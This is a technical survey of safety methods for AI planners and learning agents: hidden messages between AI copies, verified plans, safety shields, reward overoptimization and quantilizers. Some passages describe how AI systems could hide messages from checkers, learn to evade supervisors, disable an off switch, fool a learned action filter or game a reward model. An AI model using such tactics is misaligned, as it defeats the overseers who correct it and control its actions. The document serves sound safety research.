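If the sender and receiver of a hidden message share a secret code, as two copies of the same AI model might, the message can look random to everyone else. This weakens a commenter's argument, made in a separate discussion, that a hidden message is useful only if some outside system can read it, in which case the checking system should be able to read it too. It would be safer to have a trusted program randomize the direction of each bolt after the AI system finishes the design. This would destroy any message in the bolts, but engineers can randomize only details they know to be irrelevant.

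Dalrymple wanted to fund an experiment on hidden messages by the end of 2025. It was to follow the "sleeper agents" research, in which researchers trained models to hide harmful behaviour and then tested whether safety training removed it. There is no known report of such an experiment. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple stopped selecting teams for the second phase of the programme's machine-learning research shortly before applications closed, because many of the capabilities it needed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Ammann reports that £18 million intended for machine learning went to verification tools instead. Someone may still have run the experiment, but it had lost an obvious source of funding.

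### Can a proof allow for people without predicting them?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model include a set of possible actions for each person, without probabilities, and that a plan be safe whichever of these actions people take. Suppose workers at the plant can open a bypass valve that adds up to 3 mg/l of substance A to the river. If the model allows for this, the planner can schedule only 70 tonnes of production a day, but nobody can cause a violation by persuading a worker to open the valve.

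If the valve could add 12 mg/l, the verifier would reject every plan, even one that produced nothing. The engineers might then assume that workers never open the valve, but a persuasive message could make that assumption false. Locking the valve would be better, because a lock works whatever the workers believe.

This method covers only what people do. A plan that leaves the workers frightened or deceived would still pass verification as long as the river stayed clean, because the model omits their states of mind.

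Another remedy is to restrict how the AI system can influence people. Dalrymple argued that, until researchers can specify human values much more fully, highly capable systems should affect people's minds only through the agreed results of their work. This would rule out general-purpose chatbots. The critic objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, and that the approach therefore did not justify the name "Guaranteed Safe".

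A narrow channel limits how much information a planner can send, but not the physical effects of what it sends. A planner that gives one whole number from 0 to 100 each month can send only about 800 bits in ten years, enough for 100 characters, yet the planner killed the young fish by giving the number 100.

Designers could also try to remove the system's incentive to influence people. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to requiring that people's preferences stay the same, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. However, a system without this incentive may still change people by accident, and the incentive can be hard to remove, as the failure of rotation on the news site shows.

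*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how much an AI system may influence a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, such as one that intervenes as little as possible. The limit applies to the size of each shift and to the total over a set period. This brings people's preferences into the model, but nobody can observe the baseline directly, because each person lives through only one of the two histories.

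An optimizer that gains from changing people's preferences would use up the whole allowance, as it does with a risk budget. The limit therefore has to be low enough to be acceptable even if every user's preferences shift by the full amount. It also has to apply to each person separately, because if a chatbot completely changed the preferences of the most vulnerable 2% of its users and left everyone else alone, the average shift would be only 2%.

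## How do safety shields change what a learning agent learns?

Many AI agents learn by trial and error, and some of the actions they try could do harm. To prevent this, a shield checks each action against a safety specification and blocks or replaces any that violate it. Because the agent doesn't experience the results of the actions it was stopped from taking, it may never learn to avoid them itself.

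### How to compute a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a specification and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do that matters for safety. A program combines the two into a game. On each turn, the environment produces any event the abstraction permits, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if it ever violates the specification.

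The program then finds every state from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that meet the specification, removes those from which the environment can force the agent out of the set, and repeats the removal until no more states drop out. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the agent in this region, so the region is an invariant, like the limit on substance A in the riverbed.

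The paper's example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, one or two litres flow in every second, and up to one litre flows out. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. A rule that covered only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve closed again. The shield prevents the agent from opening it above 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in during those three seconds.

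A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, an approach also called masking. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces the unsafe ones. Because it acts after the agent has chosen, it also works with an agent that has finished learning.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents often learned faster. An unshielded agent learning to drive a simulated car around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one learned sooner and never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score.

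### Shields that allow some risk

If every available action carries some risk, a shield that demands certainty blocks them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one instead. For each action a, the program computes r(a), the lowest probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows a if

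δ · r(a) ≤ the lowest r of any available action.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the minimum risk. It always allows at least one action. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, agents with the shield needed far fewer episodes to learn.

This rule doesn't limit the total risk, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a task has two steps, and in each the agent can take a slow action with a 4% risk or a fast one with an 8% risk. The total risk must stay below 10%. Two slow actions carry a total risk of 7.8%, but with δ = 0.5 the shield allows two fast ones, which carry a total risk of 15.4%.

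Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on total risk without interfering with some agents that already meet it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be placed in either of two rooms, each room has an action that always causes a violation, and the limit is 50%. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one room meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always causes a violation. The shield's decision depends only on the room the agent is in. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, it can't enforce the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that takes the action only in that room and so meets the limit.

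*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps its safety guarantee while gradually allowing more behaviour as it gathers records of what agents do, though it may need a great many records. The shield normally allows only actions with a high enough probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those close to the safest, so an agent in a bad position can still act, but without the usual guarantee.

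### Which action gets the credit?

When a shield replaces an action, the designers have to decide which action the agent should associate with the resulting reward. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between dashing, which gives a reward of 10 but is unsafe, and walking, which gives a reward of 2. The shield replaces dashing with walking. The reward depends only on speed, so a dash gives 10 even if it hurts somebody. The robot keeps an estimate of each action's value, starting at 0, and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. After each reward, it moves the associated action's estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward.

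| Who gets the credit | Value of dash | Value of walk | If learning has stopped when the shield comes off | If learning continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 2 | 2 | Dashes or walks, depending on how it breaks ties | Prefers dash after 1 try |
| Only the executed action | 0 | 2 | Walks | Prefers dash after 3 tries |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 5 for each correction | −3 | 2 | Walks | Prefers dash after 5 tries |

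If the proposed action gets the credit, the robot learns that dashing and walking are equally good, because both result in a walk. If only the executed action gets the credit, dash keeps its initial value because the robot never actually dashes. Masking has the same effect. If that initial value were 5 instead of 0, the robot would propose dash every time, and it would start dashing as soon as the shield was removed.

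A penalty makes the robot prefer walking, but it doesn't change the reward of 10 for dashing. If the robot keeps learning without the shield and sometimes tries actions at random, it will discover that reward. The penalty delays the switch to dashing by only two tries compared with crediting the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise conclude that the shield must stay on after training, whether or not the designers penalize corrected actions.

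### Can an agent learn to get around its corrections?

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines how different learning algorithms respond when a supervisor changes the agent's actions.

Q-learning estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. That best action may be one the supervisor would block, so the agent learns to act as if there were no supervisor. Virtual Sarsa has the same result because it uses the value of the action the agent would choose next, even if the supervisor would replace it.

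Empirical Sarsa bases its value estimates on the next action actually executed, so it learns that states with a strict supervisor yield less reward and avoids them. Evolution strategies try out complete policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They therefore favor any policy that gets past the supervisor and gets more reward, however it does so.

In their main experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated and a real version of a task. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The table also includes two grid tasks. In one, the agent can disable an off switch to prevent interruptions.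 In the other, it can collect a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then become random.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits flaw | Tries to exploit flaw | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits flaw | Tries to exploit flaw | Yes | No |
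| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploits flaw | Yes | No |

Ten percent of the time, the agent ends up in the task it did not choose. Allowing for this, the policy found by evolution strategies earns an average of 2.7 points, more than the 1.8 earned by an agent that is honest everywhere. Empirical Sarsa's policy earns 0.6, and the Q-learning policy loses 2.6 because the supervisor keeps catching it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

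Ignoring corrections has a drawback too. The agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because their learning algorithms did not account for the random actions that followed.

The result for Q-learning depends on crediting the executed action. If the designers credit the proposed action instead, the shield's correction becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account. The proof also requires the agent to carry out every action in every state repeatedly. A shield that always blocks dash prevents this, so a Q-learning robot would never learn that dashing gives a reward of 10.

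These experiments used small, artificial tasks, but agents have also learned to defeat a more realistic safeguard. Langlois and Everitt cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent produced inputs that fooled a machine-learned action filter. A shield computed from a specification has no learned filter to fool, but an agent can still steer towards states where the shield restricts it less.

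### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking with two ways of correcting an unsafe action. Replacement substitutes another safe action, such as a random one or one from a backup controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. If an agent at the chemical works proposed 120 or 150 tonnes a day, projection would change either to 100, while random replacement could choose any output from 0 to 100.

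Projection makes an agent try actions at the edge of the safe set unusually often. In the experiments, this often left few safe actions for the next step, and small numerical errors could make a projected action unsafe.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs for each configuration. All three prevented every violation, while the unshielded agents still committed some after their performance levelled off. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and relied less on the shield than masking or projection did.

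On the quadrotor, penalizing corrected proposals produced the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection, and the reward exceeded the average for unshielded agents. Crediting the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, possibly because a replacement can be very different from anything the agent would have chosen.

Penalties don't always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only an agent without penalties found the best route, while the versions with penalties settled on worse ones. The successful agent ranked three actions at a time, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one.

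Several newer papers describe problems that arise when an agent is unaware of its shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that such agents may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. It also proves that an agent converges to the best safe policy if it is trained inside a filter that prevents every violation and restricts no more than necessary. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most post-posed shields intervene only when the agent is about to act unsafely, and can then force it into safe but inefficient behaviour.

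### What happens when the shield comes off?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested agents that could see only part of their surroundings. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had many more successful attempts to learn from. The shield helped less in a game of evading a faster robot, where the agent could often find an equally good alternative to a blocked action.

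The researchers then removed the shield from some agents after initial training, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm, averaged over six tasks.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
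| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues describe an agent that suddenly loses its shield as "overly reliant" on it. But after learning, that agent committed only about half as many violations as one that had never had a shield, so it had learned something about safe behaviour. Removing the shield gradually worked far better because the shield still blocked most unsafe actions but occasionally let the agent experience the consequences of one.

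In these tasks, however, the reward usually discouraged violations as well. For example, an agent lost 1,000 points for falling into a trap or being caught by a robot. Gradual removal would instead teach the dashing robot to dash, because every dash that got through would earn it 10. Gradual removal can therefore teach an agent to be safe only if unsafe actions also lower its reward.

More recent experiments support this distinction. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) used safety interventions during training and switched them off for testing. It also changed the learning signal for unsafe actions, and it reports that an agent can learn a safety rule this way, though without a formal guarantee. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used no shield and trained agents on tasks with restricted permissions. When training rewarded only the task, the share of attempts completed safely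 fell from 72.9% to 25.0%. When training also penalized violations, the share rose to 91.7%.

Practising only permitted behaviour may teach an agent nothing about what to avoid. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that a robot controller given further training only on demonstrations of permitted tasks still completed a prohibited task in 99.7% of attempts on one set of tasks and 100% on another. Adding demonstrations of how to stop greatly reduced these rates. After training only on stopping, the robot no longer completed any permitted task. The robot learned by imitation and had no shield, but a masked agent has a similar gap in its experience because it never sees what happens after an unsafe action.

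### Do shielded agents lean on the shield and operate at its limit?

Shielded agents can come to rely on the shield, but how much depends on how they learn. The strongest evidence of this reliance is that violations rose when Carr and colleagues suddenly removed the shield. Crediting proposed actions without a penalty also makes reliance likely, because the agent has no reason to stop proposing actions that the shield will correct. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, however, agents trained with a penalty learned to propose mostly safe actions while the shield was still on, so it rarely had to correct them.

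A low correction rate doesn't show that an agent would be safe without its shield. A masked agent, for example, proposes no unsafe actions because it can't. Developers who plan to remove a shield should first test the agent without it in a simulator, and repeat the test if the agent keeps learning.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one way an agent can depend on its shield as a benefit. In a game with an adversary, a shielded agent could concentrate on reaching its goal because it didn't have to learn to avoid the adversary by trial and error. This is efficient if the shield stays on. In another of the paper's tests, an agent trained without a shield earned a reasonable reward but fell into lava throughout training, so unshielded training didn't reliably teach avoidance either.

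There is less direct evidence that shielded agents operate at the limit. The theorem about safety filters implies that they will if the highest reward is there, as with any constrained optimizer. An agent at the chemical works that learned the best safe policy would produce 100 tonnes a day. A penalty for corrected proposals wouldn't prevent this, because 100 tonnes is allowed. If the agent's actions were slightly random, the penalty might keep it a few tonnes below the limit, since proposing 101 would reduce its reward. The agent could move closer as its actions became more precise.

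Projection can also push an agent to the edge of the safe region before it has learned anything about the reward. But if the reward doesn't favour the edge, the shield may have little effect, as in the game of evading a robot. Krasowski and colleagues' agents had to keep a pendulum upright and a quadrotor steady, so the best states were well inside the safe region.

When a shield becomes less strict, an agent may use the extra freedom. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that starts with wide bounds on unknown quantities and narrows them as measurements come in, which lets the agent explore more aggressively. At the works, lowering the upper bound from 0.13x to 0.12x mg/l would let the agent go from about 77 tonnes a day to 83. This is safe only if the new bound is correct, because the agent has a reason to use the full increase.

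### What if the shield's model is incomplete?

A shield can work with a sound overapproximation instead of an exact model. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against reaching bad states doesn't need probabilities, provided its model includes every transition that can happen. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate its specification if the model omits such a transition.

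In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the agent wins the game as soon as the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, and nothing the agent does afterwards counts as a loss. This is reasonable in a proof that covers only environments matching the abstraction, but a shield that followed the rule literally would allow every action from then on. If the shield at the works assumed that the concentration could rise by at most 0.5 mg/l a day, a rise of 0.6 in one day would switch off its protection. Engineers should make the shield move to a safe fallback instead.

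An agent could also learn to cause sudden rises in concentration if these lifted the restrictions on output. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies both steer an agent towards situations in which corrections reduce its reward less, so an agent using either method could learn this without representing the shield or the reason its output increased.

If the model omits substance B, the shield has nothing to correct. An agent that learns at the real works may switch off the filters, find that output rises, and keep them off. To make this choice, the planner needed a model of how much electricity the filters used, but a learning agent needs only the reward. Penalties for corrected actions wouldn't help, because the shield never corrects this one.

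## How is optimization pressure measured?

Researchers measure optimization pressure by comparing an optimizer's outputs with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each output when nobody selects for a high score. At a chemical plant, for example, the base distribution could describe the production plans that experienced managers would write.

### Bits of selection

The simplest measure comes from a 2008 post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes the share of base outputs that score at least as well as the chosen one and converts that share to bits:

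bits = −log₂(share of base outputs that score at least as well)

If one in 1,024 managers' plans would produce at least as much as the planner's choice, that choice represents 10 bits of selection. Each additional bit halves the share of managers' plans that would do as well.

This measures how high the choice ranks, not how much effort the search took or how much it changed the world. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI system whose only goal is to keep a coin from landing heads. The system would score only about one bit even if it vaporized the coin and built a structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin was gone.

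### KL divergence and the largest density ratio

An optimizer may produce different outputs on different occasions, so it has a distribution of its own. Let q(x) be the probability of output x under the base distribution and p(x) its probability under the optimizer. The density ratio p(x)/q(x) is the factor by which the optimizer makes x more likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the optimizer's outputs:

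KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

A limit on the largest density ratio also limits harm. Let h(x) be the harm that output x does, which is never negative. If p(x) ≤ k·q(x) for every output, then replacing each p(x) with k·q(x) can only increase the total, so

Σ p(x)h(x) ≤ k · Σ q(x)h(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most k times the base level. Suppose one in 10,000 plans written by managers would poison the river. At most 1% of the plans from an optimizer with k = 100 would then poison it. The bound holds even if nobody has heard of substance B, because h(x) is the real harm, not the harm a model predicts.

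The optimizer reaches this ceiling only if the outputs it favours most are the harmful ones. But the ceiling is useless if the base distribution is already dangerous. If 2% of the managers' plans would poison the river, a factor of 100 puts the ceiling at 200%, which rules out nothing.

### Choosing the best of 100

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. An output must be drawn to be returned, and the chance of drawing it is at most n times its base probability. With n = 100, the density ratio is therefore at most 100, or 6.6 bits. The ratio comes close to this limit for a very rare output with the top score.

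Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence satisfies

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the formula gives about 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. Many earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. In that case, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output is rare. If no output has a base probability above one in 10 million, the formula's error is at most 0.002 nats for n = 100.

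The two measures provide very different protection. In the earlier example, one in 10,000 managers' plans would poison the river. The table shows how likely the optimizer could be to poison it, given the value of only one measure. It also includes the chi-squared divergence, the average density ratio over the optimizer's outputs, minus 1.

| Measure | Highest value for best-of-100 | Highest chance of poisoning at that value |
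|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 47% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 7% |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 1% |

Best-of-100 sampling can poison the river at most 1% of the time. Another optimizer with the same KL divergence could poison it almost half the time, because KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of the probability ratio.

### Certification is also selection

A verifier changes the distribution of plans before an optimizer chooses among them. Suppose the verifier certifies 5% of the managers' plans and the works discards the rest. Each certified plan becomes 20 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest density ratio are both log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits.

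If every plan that poisons the river with substance B passes, the share of such plans rises from one in 10,000 among all plans to one in 500 among the plans that pass. Total harm may still fall, because the verifier also rejects plans that would release too much of substance A. The factor of 20 is the most that certification can increase the kinds of harm the specification doesn't cover.

Later selection multiplies this factor. If an optimizer returns the best of 100 certified plans, the largest density ratio can reach 20 × 100 = 2,000, or about 11 bits, and the chance of poisoning can reach 20%. If only one plan in a million meets the specification, certification alone accounts for about 20 bits. The bound then no longer usefully limits the chance of poisoning, and the works has to rely on the specification being right.

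### How true performance changes with KL

Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then optimize a language model to score well on it. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied how far this can go before the results get worse. Human ratings are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements, optimized language models against these proxies, and treated the large model's score as the true score.

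The true score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, the researchers fitted these curves to the gain in true score:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early gains and β how quickly overoptimization erodes them. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β for both methods.

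Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than sampling, both to improve the true score and to start lowering it. With sampling, KL grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, n. With reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

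Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. A change unrelated to the reward can increase KL a lot without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although they caution that this may depend on training settings.

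*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL did about as well, so the data don't determine the exact formula.

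*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n sampling can fall short of the best policy by an amount that grows with √n times the reward model's error. Drawing more samples can therefore make the result worse when the reward model is imperfect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain is at most

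σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. At 3.6 nats, the gain can't exceed about 2.7σ. Choosing the best of 100 samples with a perfect score gains about 2.5σ at the same divergence, so sampling comes close to the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimization can't raise the limit. A thousand times as much data raises the KL divergence at which this happens by only about 7 nats.

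To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with √(ln M), which explained about 95–99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a way of reweighting sampled responses. They have not tested the result with human preferences or reinforcement learning.

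### Why can a small KL divergence be unsafe?

A policy with a small KL divergence can still produce rare, extreme outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for scores with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

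Suppose the chance that a base output scores above t is 1/t². A score above a million then occurs once in a trillion outputs. An optimizer that raises this to once in 10,000, and otherwise leaves the distribution alone, adds at least about 100 to the average score. The KL divergence is only

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.002 nats,

about 2,000 times less than the limit for best-of-100 sampling. The density ratio for the extreme outputs is 100 million.

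If these scores are high only because the reward model is wrong, the optimizer has gained almost nothing of value, since 99.99% of its outputs are as good as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", where the proxy score becomes enormous but true utility is no higher than at the start. A chatbot's extreme outputs might be harmless nonsense, but at the chemical works the same shift could turn a one-in-a-trillion disaster into one that happens once in every ten thousand plans.

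The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. The researchers also tested two open-source reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test was ambiguous. When they searched for text that one of the models would overrate, using the best example 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Exploiting these models' extreme scores would therefore have taken a lot of optimization pressure.

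Weakening the KL penalty can make true utility grow without limit if true utility is light-tailed and has no upper bound, and if the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. That independence is doubtful in practice, however. A cap on the reward would prevent the proxy score from becoming enormous, but harmful outputs could still reach the cap.

### Penalizing unusual states as well as actions

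*Correlated Proxies* recommends penalizing the chi-squared divergence because it uses large density ratios in full instead of taking their logarithms. In the example with the million-point scores, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000, while the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats.

The paper also recommends comparing the states that policies visit, as well as their actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gave slightly less insulin than usual took actions close to those of the base policy. But the small differences added up, and the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on visited states can detect this change.

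The paper supports these recommendations with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak in the worst case. They calculate the least favourable true reward that has the required correlation with the proxy, and train the policy against it. Their bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.8 in the same example. They also report better worst-case results than the original method in five environments.

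The next table gives the median true reward over five runs in the *Correlated Proxies* experiments, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy or penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
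| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

For glucose control, including visited states in the penalty mattered much more than replacing KL with chi-squared. When the penalty was based on states alone, KL gave a higher median reward than chi-squared for both traffic control and pandemic response. Developers who can't observe the true reward would also have to estimate the right penalty strength.

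The guarantees don't cover a policy that visits states the base policy never reaches, so the works would have no assurance about a production process that no manager had ever used. Estimating r is also difficult, because a few thousand sampled plans may not include the one in 10,000 that poisons the river.

### What if nobody knows the base distribution?

These figures all depend on the base distribution. Suppose the planner chooses 100 tonnes a day. If the base distribution gives equal probability to each whole number from 0 to 100, that choice represents 6.7 bits of selection. If managers choose 100 tonnes only once in 1,000 plans, it represents about 10 bits. If they always choose 100 tonnes, it represents no selection, even though the young fish still die.

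Quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution, need a base that people have reason to trust. A base taken from managers' past plans, for example, limits harm only if those plans were reasonably safe. Developers must also count every stage of selection. If they draw 100 plans in each of ten rounds, revise the prompt between rounds, and keep the best plan overall, they have selected from 1,000 plans, and their revisions may have added further pressure.

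A finished output alone doesn't show how much selection produced it. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, but Yudkowsky points out that an observer can't tell whether somebody wanted that sequence without knowing their preferences. He also accepts that exact calculations are impossible for most real problems.

An engineer who receives a certified plan from an unknown generator cannot tell from the certificate how much optimization produced the plan. The certificate would be identical whether the plan was the first one the generator produced or the highest-scoring of a billion. To apply the bound on harm, the engineer needs a record of how the generator chose the plan, or control over the sampling.

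## Does random or good-enough selection among certified options reduce the danger?

Random selection limits harms that are rare among the options, if the system draws from a distribution that people have reason to trust. Accepting any good-enough option guarantees much less, because a good-enough option can still be extreme.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". A limit of 10 mg/l in the river meets this condition, since a plan that keeps to the limit can't do any better on the specification. If the specification instead demanded the cleanest possible river, a system could always do more, for example by shutting down another farm upstream.

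A specification like this removes the pressure on substance A but not the pressure from the task objective. The planner still searches the certified set for the plan with the highest tonnage, and that plan still kills the young fish. To relieve that pressure too, engineers have to change how the planner chooses among certified plans.

### Accepting, sampling and quantilizing

A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a set threshold. Uniform sampling gives every option the same chance of being chosen. A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction q.

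Suppose the planner chooses a whole number of tonnes from 0 to 100, the verifier certifies all 101 options, and any output above 80 kills young fish.

| Way of choosing | Chance of killing the young fish |
|---|---|
| Take the highest output | 100% |
| Accept some output of at least 60 tonnes | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Draw uniformly from all outputs | 20% |
| Draw uniformly from outputs of at least 60 tonnes | 49% |
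| Quantilize with q = 10% and a uniform base | 100% |

The satisficer's result depends on how it searches. A program that tries outputs from 60 upwards settles on 60, while one that tries them from 100 downwards settles on 100. A hostile system could look for the acceptable plan that does the most damage. Drawing plans at random provides protection that the modest target does not. A satisficer that draws plans at random from a base distribution and takes the first one that reaches the threshold works like a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of base plans that reach it.

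The result of uniform sampling depends on how engineers count the options. If a 100-tonne plan can use any of 1,000 staffing rotas and a 50-tonne plan only ten, a uniform draw over complete plans picks 100 tonnes a hundred times as often as 50. Engineers would also never propose most of the possible combinations of valve settings. A quantilizer therefore usually needs a base distribution from people, or from a model that imitates them.

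In the last row, the quantilizer does no better than the maximizer because every output in its top tenth is above 80 tonnes, and choosing at random among high-scoring options can't avoid a harm they all share.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Taylor's example of the problem is a system that must make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer with q = 10% would pick at random from the most profitable tenth of a base distribution, such as the strategies that human traders use. No strategy becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so by the density-ratio inequality the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the base level.

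Let k be the average hidden harm under the base distribution, in the same units as the score. A quantilizer then guarantees

expected true value ≥ average score in the top fraction q − k/q.

Suppose managers' outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 tonnes a day, and their plans do hidden harm worth half a tonne a day on average.

| q | Average output | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed value |
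|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitate the managers) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

In this example, q = 10% gives the best guarantee. Lowering q further increases output slightly, but the possible harm grows much faster. If no value of q gives a positive guarantee and doing nothing is harmless, the planner should produce nothing.

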